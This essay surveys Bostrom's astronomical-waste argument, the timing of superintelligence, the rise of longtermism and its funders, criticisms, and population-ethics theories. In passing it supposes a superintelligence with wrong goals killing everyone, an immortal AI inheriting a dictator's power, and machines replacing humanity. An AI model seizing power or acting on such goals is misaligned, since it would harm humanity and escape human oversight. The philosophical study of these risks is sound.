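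Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", in which someone unsure about ethics gives several theories a share of the votes. He pointed out that philosophers routinely ask what follows from a position without adopting it, and that he had done this with the impersonal view in his earlier papers.

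This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but a weaker one of how Bostrom presents the results. The title mentions existing people, and the abstract mentions the person-affecting stance. But in the conclusion he says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, which is true only if nobody counts except the patients. In the PDF of the working paper, he also writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, whereas in the online version it "becomes plausible".

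Bostrom and his critics also disagreed about what people care about. Critics pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage as evidence that governments look far ahead. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their current citizens, and that they act more like someone trying to benefit those citizens than someone trying to benefit all possible future people equally. He is probably right about that, but a person can care much less about future people than about her neighbours and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

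Even limited concern for the future changes the results a great deal. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the example with a 20% risk falling at a continuous 10% a year, this lengthens the wait from three and a half months to more than ten years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 7%.

### Objections on behalf of existing people

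Other critics argue that the models misrepresent the interests of people alive today. Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly counts wellbeing and ignores preferences, such as people's desire for their children to have good lives and for the world to continue after them. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

Bostrom thinks that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because an old person might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. That seems reasonable for families whose members are all alive, but it doesn't cover a couple who want grandchildren they don't yet have, or anybody who wants humanity to go on. Bostrom told one critic that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis from the impersonal perspective. But existing people have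 this wish, so a model of what is good for them can leave it out only by assuming that their wellbeing is all that matters to them.

The surgery analogy also makes it look as if everyone at risk has agreed to the operation. A patient decides for herself, but a government or company that launched superintelligence would decide for billions of people, including the young and healthy, who have the most to lose. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's consent would be too much, since that would amount to a ban, but he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. He calls it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict, but he responds by giving some people's interests more weight, and doesn't discuss who has the right to impose the risk.

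He says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die, which makes the problem worse. As one reader pointed out, the simple model would then favor killing 97% of the population so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would be 42 years instead of 40. Most people would find this far worse than a gamble in which everybody faces the same odds. A prioritarian could object to it, but the two options are equal when judged only by average life expectancy.

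The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. Several readers thought AI might instead leave many people in permanent servitude to the AI or to whoever controlled it. If a failed launch could lead to 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years are good, each percentage point of that risk would cancel a percentage point of the chance of success. In the paper, Bostrom considers only the more hopeful alternative, that some or all humans might survive a misaligned superintelligence. He says this could make an even higher risk of misalignment tolerable.

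Finally, superintelligence may not be the only way for people alive today to live much longer. Critics suggested anti-ageing research and cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would make it better to wait. He thinks there is some chance that existing preservation methods already work, but very few people sign up for them, and research on ageing has been slow. In one scenario he models, where AGI is available now with an 80% risk of catastrophe, the best pause is 6.3 years at today's death rates, but it would be 18 years if medicine had already brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old.

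## How did the argument shape longtermist priorities?

Bostrom's 2003 paper compares safety with speed, but readers soon used it to compare safety with every other good cause. In a June 2007 post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, a stock market speculator named Peter applied the paper to philanthropy. He wrote that, under most reasonable ethical systems that aren't completely selfish or very parochial, philanthropists should work mainly on preventing the extinction of intelligent life. Bostrom hadn't gone quite that far, because his person-affecting utilitarian also cares about speed and he left open what mixed ethical views would recommend.

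Around 2017, Ord and MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" for the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Bostrom's paper is one source of this view, though some people share its priorities for other reasons.

### From the 2003 paper to *The Precipice*

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, three years before *Utilitas* published Bostrom's paper. In an early essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, he called for superhuman intelligence as soon as possible and pointed to the 150,000 people who die every day. His reasoning was close to the case for speed on behalf of existing people. He later put safety first because he thought a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, a worry that doesn't depend on how many people could live around distant stars. Yudkowsky and Bostrom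 moved in the same transhumanist circles, so their similar views are poor evidence that either of them got his priorities from this argument.

Better evidence comes from 2014, when Yudkowsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser debated the subject with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to the summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, confusion about whether "existential risk" includes never settling space took up much of the first nine pages of the transcript.

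Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its major donors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, according to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) cited his 2003 paper and extended its reasoning into a general case for reducing existential risk. The earlier paper had mainly compared safety with colonizing space sooner, but he now compared it with "ordinary" goods, such as saving a billion lives.

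He also used much larger numbers, estimating that computers across the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Suppose this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct. Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give 10³⁰:

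10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰.

He therefore understates his result by a factor of ten billion, but this doesn't change his conclusion. A reader could take this as a sign that the argument is strong, or as a reason to distrust any method in which an error that large doesn't matter.

Bostrom restates maxipok in the same paper, again as a rule of thumb. He says there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe, but that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy."

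People often objected that the argument rested on esoteric moral philosophy, especially the idea that the value of extra people grows in proportion to their number. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead tried to show that the distant future is overwhelmingly important without committing himself to such a specific view, as he explains in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*. He argued that humanity's long-term trajectory matters most, and that it can change for better or worse without any catastrophe.

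In *The Precipice*, Ord, Bostrom's colleague at the institute, kept the concept of existential risk but gave more reasons to care about it. He suggested, for example, that we owe something to later generations because earlier ones worked and made sacrifices for us. He also estimated the total risk over the next century at one in six, and the risk from AI alone at one in ten.

### What does strong longtermism keep, and what does it drop?

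Greaves and MacAskill name Bostrom's 2003 paper and Beckstead's thesis as precedents for *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, such as which career to choose or how to spend money that can go to any cause, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, which begins about 100 years from now. They also argue that these options do much more good in the far future than in the near future.

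They keep Bostrom's assumption that the date of a benefit doesn't matter in itself, and admit that even a modest rate of pure time discounting would defeat their argument. They also keep his method of multiplying small changes in probability by very large stakes. But they generalise the choice between settling space and never doing so by looking for "persistent states", conditions that would last an extremely long time once the world entered them. Human extinction is one such state, and humanity's continued existence is another. If two persistent states differ greatly in value, the world is not yet in either, and we can change the odds of ending up in the better one, then our influence won't fade with time.

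A dictatorship could be a third. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that an authoritarian country develops artificial superintelligence first, uses it to dominate the world, and eventually hands power to an AI that shares the leader's goals and never dies. The population might be enormous, and it might well settle the stars. Bostrom's definition of existential risk could cover this outcome, but it would count as a success in his 2003 calculation, which measures success by whether settlement happens.

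This example lets Greaves and MacAskill argue without assuming total utilitarianism. If billions of people will live under one regime or another, someone can prefer the better regime without thinking that extra happy people make the world better. She can even think that the future will be bad on balance, since a bad future can still be made less bad. They accept that the case for preventing extinction depends much more on controversial views about creating people.

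To test whether longtermist priorities depend on space settlement, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" calculates how many lives $100 would save under three estimates of the number of future people. For comparison, $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives in the near future, at $4,000 a life.

| Spending | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
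| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century. On that estimate, bednets are slightly more cost-effective than pandemic preparedness and much more cost-effective than asteroid detection, but AI safety is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets. Strong longtermism can therefore be defended without assuming space settlement, but nearly all its practical support then comes from AI safety.

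The AI figures are also the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on what AI safety work achieves. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the next century, well below the median estimate of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. If both numbers were 0.001%, $100 would save only 0.001 lives on the smallest estimate of the future's size, fewer than the same money would save through bednets. They consider that combination unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree.

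Strong longtermism alone doesn't imply Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, argues that faster economic growth should be a top moral priority because it will make future generations richer. He could accept that the far future matters most and still disagree with Bostrom about how to improve it.

### How did a priority on safety become a priority on AI?

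To prioritize AI among existential risks, longtermists needed a claim about where the danger lies. Bostrom had held since 2002 that the greatest dangers come mostly from advanced technology. In 2013 he pointed out that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology or machine intelligence. Ord later attributed more than half of the total existential risk to AI. AI also matters to people who reject Bostrom's view of extinction, because it could affect how well future people live as well as whether they exist.

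Karnofsky, whose foundation became the leading funder of this work, had doubts about the argument. The foundation began as GiveWell Labs, the part of GiveWell that studied more speculative causes, then became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) reported that many people had cited "Astronomical Waste" to him as evidence that reducing catastrophic risks was the best way to do good. He agreed that most of our impact may come from effects on future generations, and saw "no obvious analytical flaw" in Bostrom's claim about the number of possible lives. But he gave the argument only limited weight because it relied on specific, largely speculative predictions about the distant future, and he didn't think it rational to let such an argument play an overwhelming role in his decisions.

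Karnofsky also doubted that accepting the argument would change much in practice. He thought that people who took solid opportunities to do good had a better record of improving the far future than people who acted on theories about it. Those who developed the steam engine, for example, helped later generations in ways they could not have foreseen. People also learn more from tangible projects, because they can see whether the projects have succeeded. And since Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent stagnation, he pointed out that "Minimize existential risk!" could justify almost anything that makes people more capable, including health programmes for the poor.

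This last point weakens the 2003 maxim as practical advice more than it weakens the argument. Bednets may help prevent stagnation, but someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning would still have to ask whether bednets help more than work aimed directly at the largest risks. The complaint about speculation is more serious, since multiplying a guess about the next billion years doesn't make it more reliable.

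Karnofsky later gave a different reason to focus on the long term. In *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series of articles, he argued that our century could shape the whole future, largely because of advanced AI. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, presented the series as part of the worldview behind the strategy and grants of Open Philanthropy's longtermist team. This worldview still places great importance on the far future, but it also includes a claim about timing that does not follow from the number of stars. If transformative AI were a thousand years away, funders would have much less reason to work on it now.

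Spending on AI safety and policy was small at first. Greaves and MacAskill describe Open Philanthropy as the only major foundation with a key focus on this area, and report that it was spending under $30 million a year on it in 2020. At that rate, it would have needed more than 33 years to spend the $1 billion in their calculation.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* applies the same reasoning to careers. In its example, a young graduate called Adam can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. The paper concludes that the considerations favouring donations to AI safety also favour training as a safety researcher. 80,000 Hours advises people on this kind of choice.

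Beckstead ran another funder, the FTX Future Fund, and MacAskill advised it. Sam Bankman-Fried financed the fund with the proceeds of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year. In November FTX collapsed and the fund's staff resigned. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

### What did Elon Musk endorse?

Journalists often cite Musk as the argument's most powerful supporter. On 24 May 2022 he retweeted a link to the 2003 paper with the words "Likely the most important paper ever written". Deccan Herald's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania* could be read as saying that he wrote the words himself. But Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, attributes them to the tweet Musk shared, in Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022).

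Musk's best-known endorsement in his own words was of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. On 2 August 2022, he wrote "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy" above MacAskill's announcement of the book (Musk, 2022). The book argues for longtermism, but endorsing it is not the same as endorsing Bostrom's argument about delay.

There is also little reason to think the paper led Musk to pursue space travel. He donated to the Mars Society in 2001 and founded SpaceX in 2002, the year before *Utilitas* published the paper. He often describes a Mars colony as insurance against disasters on Earth, which fits Bostrom's priority on safety if the colony could survive without Earth. In an email quoted by Deccan Herald, Bostrom said his impression was that Musk follows no particular school and reaches his own conclusions. Musk did give about $10 million to the Future of Life Institute,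 which used some of it to help fund Bostrom's institute.

### Could cosmic stakes excuse harm to people alive today?

Torres argues that if reducing existential risk is priority number one, two, three and four, then racism, poverty and even genocide become minor problems unless they threaten humanity's long-term prospects. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that the worst disasters of the twentieth century were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and also objects to treating people as containers, important only because they allow value to exist.

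Some of this misreads the 2003 paper. Torres says that Musk wants to settle space as quickly as possible "just like Bostrom", but Bostrom tells total utilitarians to accept millions of years of delay for a little more safety. Torres also reports Bostrom's conclusion about existential risk, though, and the complaint about other problems doesn't depend on the mistake. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that saving a billion lives almost certainly matters more, in absolute terms, for its effect on existential risk than for its direct benefit to the people saved. Anyone who acts on that belief has to regard most present suffering as secondary.

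Peter Singer, whose work on poverty inspired effective altruism, raised a related worry in an essay responding to one of Karnofsky's blog posts (Singer, 2021; republished by Common Dreams, 2021). He accepted that extinction deserves attention but warned against making it an overriding concern. He recalled that Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of history to justify their crimes, though he added that he didn't suspect today's longtermists of favouring atrocities. He recommended reducing extinction risk in ways that also benefit people who are alive now or will be soon.

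Greaves and MacAskill appeal to moral constraints to answer the charge that their argument permits atrocities. They argue that people should choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious constraint rules it out and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They claim that decisions about donations and careers today meet these conditions. Torture and mass killing would violate serious constraints, so the argument does not permit either. Greaves and MacAskill add that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

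This answer works for people who already believe in such constraints. A strict total utilitarian, Bostrom's intended reader, has only the second reply, which depends on the facts of each case. She can point out that people who commit atrocities for a distant goal usually fail to reach it, and that a movement known to tolerate atrocities would lose the trust it needs. These are good reasons, but they don't guarantee that she would reject an atrocity in every case.

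Constraints also don't answer the charge of neglect, because a donor who chooses AI safety over bednets violates nobody's rights. Here Greaves and MacAskill largely accept what their critics object to. They deny that helping people now does little good, but think that helping the far future does many times more. They offer examples of duties to act even when the expected benefit to any one person is tiny, such as voting in an election or fighting in the Second World War. In a footnote to *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they admit that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

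Singer's recommendation would avoid some of this conflict, since preparing for pandemics protects people now as well as later. But on the longtermist assumptions behind Greaves and MacAskill's table, $100 spent on AI safety does 5,000 times as much good as $100 spent on preparing for pandemics. A longtermist would follow Singer only if she gave extra weight to present people or distrusted these figures.

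Other longtermists appeal to cooperation. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on an argument that would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting mainly the benefits to living citizens, already supports far more spending to reduce catastrophic risks. Voters could accept such a policy, and it would achieve most of the risk reduction that strong longtermists want.

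A person who is unsure about ethics can also limit the argument's influence. Karnofsky gave weight to the possibility that arguments about the far future are mistaken and that helping people now is the best way to do good. But if someone multiplies her confidence in each moral theory by the value at stake under it, the theory under which 10⁵² lives are at stake will determine her choice, even if she thinks it very unlikely to be true. If she instead gives each theory a share of her budget, or of the votes in a moral parliament, the interests of people alive today will still carry some weight however large the future might be.

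### Longtermism in 2025 and 2026

Longtermism now has a substantial academic literature, much of it critical. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), published by Oxford University Press, has 30 substantive chapters by supporters and critics. One of its editors, David Thorstad, has argued that reducing risk today is worth much less if the risk stays high in later centuries. In other chapters, Charlotte Unruh argues against a moral duty to make the future go best, and Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden dispute that reducing extinction risk is uniquely cost-effective.

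The institutions have changed as well. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. People no longer need to care much about distant galaxies to do such work, because those who expect powerful AI within a few years can be motivated by fear for their own lives. The same expectation has divided people who accept Bostrom's older argument from those who put existing people first, as seen in the dispute over his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

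The charge of neglect has become more concrete since Musk helped dismantle USAID, the American foreign aid agency, in 2025. Singer told Deccan Herald that anyone who was altruistic at all would have paid more attention to the effect on hundreds of millions of people. MacAskill said that longtermism does not mean ignoring present suffering for the sake of speculative futures, and that safeguarding the future requires international cooperation and the institutions that make it possible. The critic and the longtermist both object to the dismantling, though MacAskill does so partly out of concern for the future.

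Philosophers also disagree about how far the doctrine reaches. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter of the Oxford volume, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments, if they succeed, establish only a minimal version, on which a little more money or work would currently do an enormous amount of good in a few neglected areas. A more expansive version holds that effects on the far future should guide nearly all important choices, even after society has spent much more on improving them. Greaves and MacAskill had already said they weren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which version is more plausible.

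## Does the argument depend on total utilitarianism?

Bostrom thinks his argument should persuade total utilitarians and anyone else who believes that a significant part of what matters adds up across people and doesn't depend on when it occurs.

A small example helps to test this. Suppose ten people exist, each with a welfare of 1, where 0 is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. We can *improve* all ten lives, raising them to 2, or *expand* the population by adding new people at 1.5. Improving stands for helping people alive today, and expanding for making sure that humanity has a future. The table shows how much value each choice adds on several theories. (The numbers are comparable only within a row.)

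| Theory | Improve | Add 1,000 people | Add 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 10 | 1,500 | 1.5 million |
| Critical level of 1 | 10 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Critical level of 1.6 | 10 | −100 | −100,000 |
| Average utilitarianism | 1 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Extra lives add less and less | 9 | 127 | 141 |
| Asymmetry | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On a critical-level view, a new person adds only the amount by which her welfare exceeds a fixed threshold. Average utilitarians care about average welfare, which newcomers at 1.5 can raise by at most half a point. The theory in the fifth row multiplies average welfare by 100n/(n + 100), where n is the number of people, so the multiplier grows with the population but never reaches 100. Defenders of the asymmetry think we have a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones.

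Bostrom is right about theories with an additive part, because that part outweighs the rest as the population grows. If someone values the average plus 1% of the total, improving lives scores 1.1 and adding a million people scores 15,000.5. Critical-level views are also additive, so the stakes remain huge. But a threshold of 1.6 would make the future a huge loss.

Someone can put safety before speed without putting it before every other cause. Suppose we lose ten of the million newcomers to a delay. For a total utilitarian, losing all million is 100,000 times as bad as the delay. For an average utilitarian, it is about ten billion times as bad, because losing only ten newcomers hardly changes the average. An average utilitarian can therefore prefer safety to speed even more strongly than a total utilitarian does, and still think that helping the ten existing people matters more than either.

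The asymmetry is harder to assess. On a simple version, if ten of the newcomers would have a welfare of −2, expanding has a value of −20, however happy the rest are. Any vast future would contain some miserable lives, so this version seems to favour extinction. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) draws on an earlier paper, in which he argues that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that we shouldn't have children.

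Adding 1,000 people at a welfare level of 1.5 is better than adding the same people at 1.2, so the two additions can't both be exactly as good as adding nobody. Those who think adding happy people is neutral may reply that a world with the extra people is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without them. A mostly happy future with some misery might then be neither better nor worse than extinction. The philosopher John Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it lets happy newcomers cancel out a real harm although their existence isn't a benefit.

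### The people and animals who exist anyway

The table leaves out everyone who exists, or once existed, whichever option we choose. A total utilitarian can ignore them because they add the same amount to the total under both options, but an average utilitarian can't. Suppose a million mice, each with a welfare of 0, have already lived and died. Improving the ten people's lives now raises the average by about 0.00001, while adding 1,000 people raises it by about 0.0015, so adding people does 150 times as much good, as it does for a total utilitarian. Even four such mice would be enough to make adding people the better choice.

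Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that many non-additive theories behave like this. They call the lives our choices don't affect the *background population*. As this population grows, each theory in the next table ranks options more like an additive theory does.

| Non-additive theory | Additive theory it approaches | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Critical-level view, with the background's average welfare as the threshold | The background's average stays fixed as it grows |
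| Extra lives add less and less | The same | The same |
| Total or average welfare, minus a penalty for inequality | Prioritarianism | The background's distribution of welfare stays fixed, and the penalty varies smoothly |
| Less weight for people higher in the ranking, levelling off above zero | Total utilitarianism | The distribution stays fixed, and nobody affected is worse off than the worst-off in the background |

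One exception is a theory in which the weight shrinks by a fixed proportion with each step up the ranking. Such a theory approaches one that gives absolute priority to the worst off. Adding any number of excellent lives can then make the world worse, just because enough slightly better lives already exist. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it "seems crazy to us".

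The result also depends on a large enough background population. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. Even if we weight animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the mammals are equivalent to about 10¹³ humans.

They then ask how much present welfare an average utilitarian should give up to reduce existential risk. In their example, ten billion people now have a welfare of 1, the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and survival would bring 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2. With no background population, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about 2% of present welfare. With a background population of 10¹³ at an average welfare of 0, reducing the risk by 0.025 percentage points is worth roughly all present welfare. With a background population of 10²⁰,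 a reduction of 0.000005 percentage points is worth that much, and the average utilitarian agrees almost exactly with the critical-level view.

Earth's past animals are too few to produce full agreement for the much larger futures Bostrom describes. With 10⁵² future people in the same example and the background still at 10²⁰, the rate levels off at about one in 40 billion. That is still an enormous priority, but making the future bigger no longer raises it. Full agreement would require a background population larger than the future one, such as many alien civilisations beyond our reach. Tarsney and Thomas think this is possible, since the universe is at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever settle, but they are much less confident of it.

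The average welfare of the background population can matter even more than its size. If the background consists mostly of small wild animals, its average welfare is probably close to zero or negative, so adding future people counts as a gain even if their lives are only modestly good. But if it consists mostly of aliens with a welfare of 1.8, adding our 1,000 people at 1.5 counts as a loss of 300. An average utilitarian might therefore need to know the welfare of distant aliens before deciding whether to save humanity.

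She could avoid this by considering only the part of the universe that she can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that we want to make the world better, not just our part of it. They also show that two people with the same values and information who follow this rule at different times can together bring about an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have brought about. Even this rule leaves a background population, because most of our choices barely change how many wild animals will live over the next century or how well they fare.

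### The Repugnant Conclusion

Total utilitarians also face a well-known objection. Their view implies that, however good the lives in one population, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten people each with a welfare of 2 have a total of 20, while 10,000 people each with a welfare of 0.01 have a total of 100, so total utilitarians must judge the second population better.

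Most people accept some trade-off between the quality and quantity of lives. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives an example: almost everyone would prefer our world of eight billion people to a world containing one slightly happier person. Critics of total utilitarianism think it takes such trade-offs too far. But *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) reports formal proofs that nobody can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without giving up something else.

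A critical-level view with a threshold of 1 avoids it by giving the 10,000 barely good lives a negative score. But it gives 1,000 people with welfare 0.9 a score of −100 and ten people with welfare −2 a score of only −30, which implies that creating a thousand fairly good lives is worse than creating ten miserable ones. Average utilitarianism implies that if everyone is in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony makes the world better.

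They don't entirely escape the Repugnant Conclusion either. With the million mice in the background, adding 10,000 people at 0.01 raises the average about five times as much as adding ten people at 2. Tarsney and Thomas call this Repugnant Addition.

Baker (2024) notes that many philosophers still think we must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and discusses "lexical" views, on which no number of barely good lives can outweigh enough excellent ones. The difficulty is where to draw the line. We can get from an excellent life to a barely good one by a series of tiny steps, and at one of those steps a tiny drop in quality must be a loss that no number of extra people could make up for.

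The objection does less damage to Bostrom's argument than to total utilitarianism. He expects future lives to be good, and someone who sets the welfare threshold at 1 would still consider the loss of a vast population at 1.5 a disaster. The Repugnant Conclusion matters more once people have settled the stars and must decide how to use them. A total utilitarian would then want the greatest sum of welfare, even if that meant many more people living much worse lives.

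### Reasons to prevent extinction that don't count possible people

In *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, Beckstead tries to make the argument without assuming that extra people make the world better. He starts from Parfit's example of a community that uses up its resources, which makes the quality of life slightly higher for two centuries, then much lower for many centuries. The policy makes none of the later people worse off, because they would not have existed without it (the non-identity problem), but it still seems clearly wrong.

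Beckstead explains this with a Principle of Scale. If we ensure that some number of future people have better lives than the people who would otherwise have taken their place, the good we do is proportional to that number. Ensuring that 1,000 future people have lives worth 1.5 rather than 1.2 adds 300, while improving the lives of the ten existing people adds 10. Average utilitarians agree about this ratio, because the population size is the same either way.

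This argument supports giving overwhelming priority to making the future better if there is one. Beckstead says explicitly that it is not an argument that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important. Some readers doubted that the principle extends to astronomical numbers. One pointed out that our reasons for accepting it in ordinary cases might not apply there, and that we might accept it for people who live at the same time but not for people who live at different times.

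Other philosophers give reasons to prevent extinction itself. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks many of us would lose interest in much of what we do. Cancer research, for instance, would have little point if a cure were decades away. On his view, our own lives would go worse without a future for humanity, even if we never met anyone in it.

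Johann Frick, in Fanciullo's summary, argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as wonders of nature and great works of art are, and that people who value it properly will want to ensure its survival. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, takes a contractualist approach, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four possible objections to extinction. She accepts two, that existing people would suffer or die and that they would be psychologically traumatised, but rejects the loss of unborn people and the loss of civilisation. If everyone decided to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, it is hard to see what a contractualist could object to.

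These reasons support a strong priority, but not one that overwhelms everything else, because none of them grows in proportion to the number of people who might live. If humanity is like a great work of art, its destruction would be a terrible loss, but losing a future of 10⁵² people would not be 10³⁶ times as bad as losing one of 10¹⁶. These reasons also don't cover everything Bostrom calls an existential catastrophe. If humanity stayed contentedly on Earth for another billion years, Frick could say that people had responded to humanity's value quite well, while a total utilitarian would think that nearly all the value the universe could have held had been lost.

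### Would future lives be worth living?

The example has so far assumed that the newcomers will be happy. Mogensen notes that Parfit wrote in his last years that our descendants "might" make the future very good, not that they will. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life, and some writers on animals and the environment think that other species would be better off without us.

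Many of the pessimists give extra weight to suffering. Knutsson describes a theory by Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain, so a single miserable person among the million newcomers could make expansion the worse choice. A less extreme view holds that only the very worst suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. Mogensen objects that this view makes extinction seem desirable. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* replies that the view is only part of an ethical theory, and other values in the theory might count against extinction.

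Even people who weigh happiness and suffering equally could fear the future. Mogensen mentions that digital minds might be easy to copy and capable of much better or much worse experiences than ours. He also mentions the worry that we might treat them as tools, as we now treat many animals. Space settlement could then support trillions of terrible lives instead of trillions of good ones, in which case it would be better to delay it.

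*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) points out that expert forecasts of politics and economics are little better than chance after five or ten years, while longtermists assume that lives will be good for millions of years or more. It argues that if we are completely ignorant of whether the future will be good or bad, we should consider a good future and an equally bad one equally likely. The expected value of the long-term future would then be zero, and preventing extinction would matter only for the sake of the people who would otherwise be killed.

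The paper considers an existing proposal to spend $250 billion on strengthening health systems and so reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe this century by 1%. The original analysis assumed that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ years of life, and on most of its estimates the plan saved a year of life for less than the $100 it costs a top health charity. If only people alive today count, extinction would mean the loss of 4 × 10¹¹ years of life, and the health charities save a year of life for less money than the plan on five of the six estimates. But if the probability that the future will be good rises from 50% to just 50.1%, the plan is again cheaper on four of the six.

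The paper takes this as a sign that the case for reducing risk is fairly robust unless we are completely ignorant, but the same arithmetic also works in reverse. If the probability is 49.9%, humanity's survival is an expected loss of about 10¹³ years of good life, about 25 times as many years as people alive today would lose to extinction. Our decision about whether to save humanity would therefore depend on whether the probability is 49.9% or 50.1%, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish the two.

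We probably aren't that ignorant. People try to make their own lives go well and usually have some success, which is a reason to expect more good than bad in lives controlled by those who live them. This reason is weaker for animals, and for digital minds that someone else controls. Greaves and MacAskill point out that someone worried about those cases can still try to make the future less bad.

### What would count as a worthy successor?

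Bostrom's argument gives the survival of the human species no value in itself. He counts simulated people, and he defines existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life. If machines replaced us and led good lives throughout the supercluster, a total utilitarian would consider the future a success, whatever she thought of how they had replaced us. If they spread just as far but had no experiences and nothing else of value, humanity's potential would be lost. Bostrom doesn't discuss this second case in the 2003 paper, and his references to the probability of "colonization" could mislead, because the machines would have colonised the whole supercluster. But he wants to maximise worthwhile lives, and by that measure this outcome could be as great a catastrophe as leaving the galaxies empty.

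It may be hard to tell the two cases apart. Most philosophers think that a being needs conscious experience to matter morally. In an interview recorded with Qureshi and Wiblin in December 2025, Mogensen argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If he is right, even a complete theory of consciousness wouldn't be enough to determine which machine civilisations were worth having.

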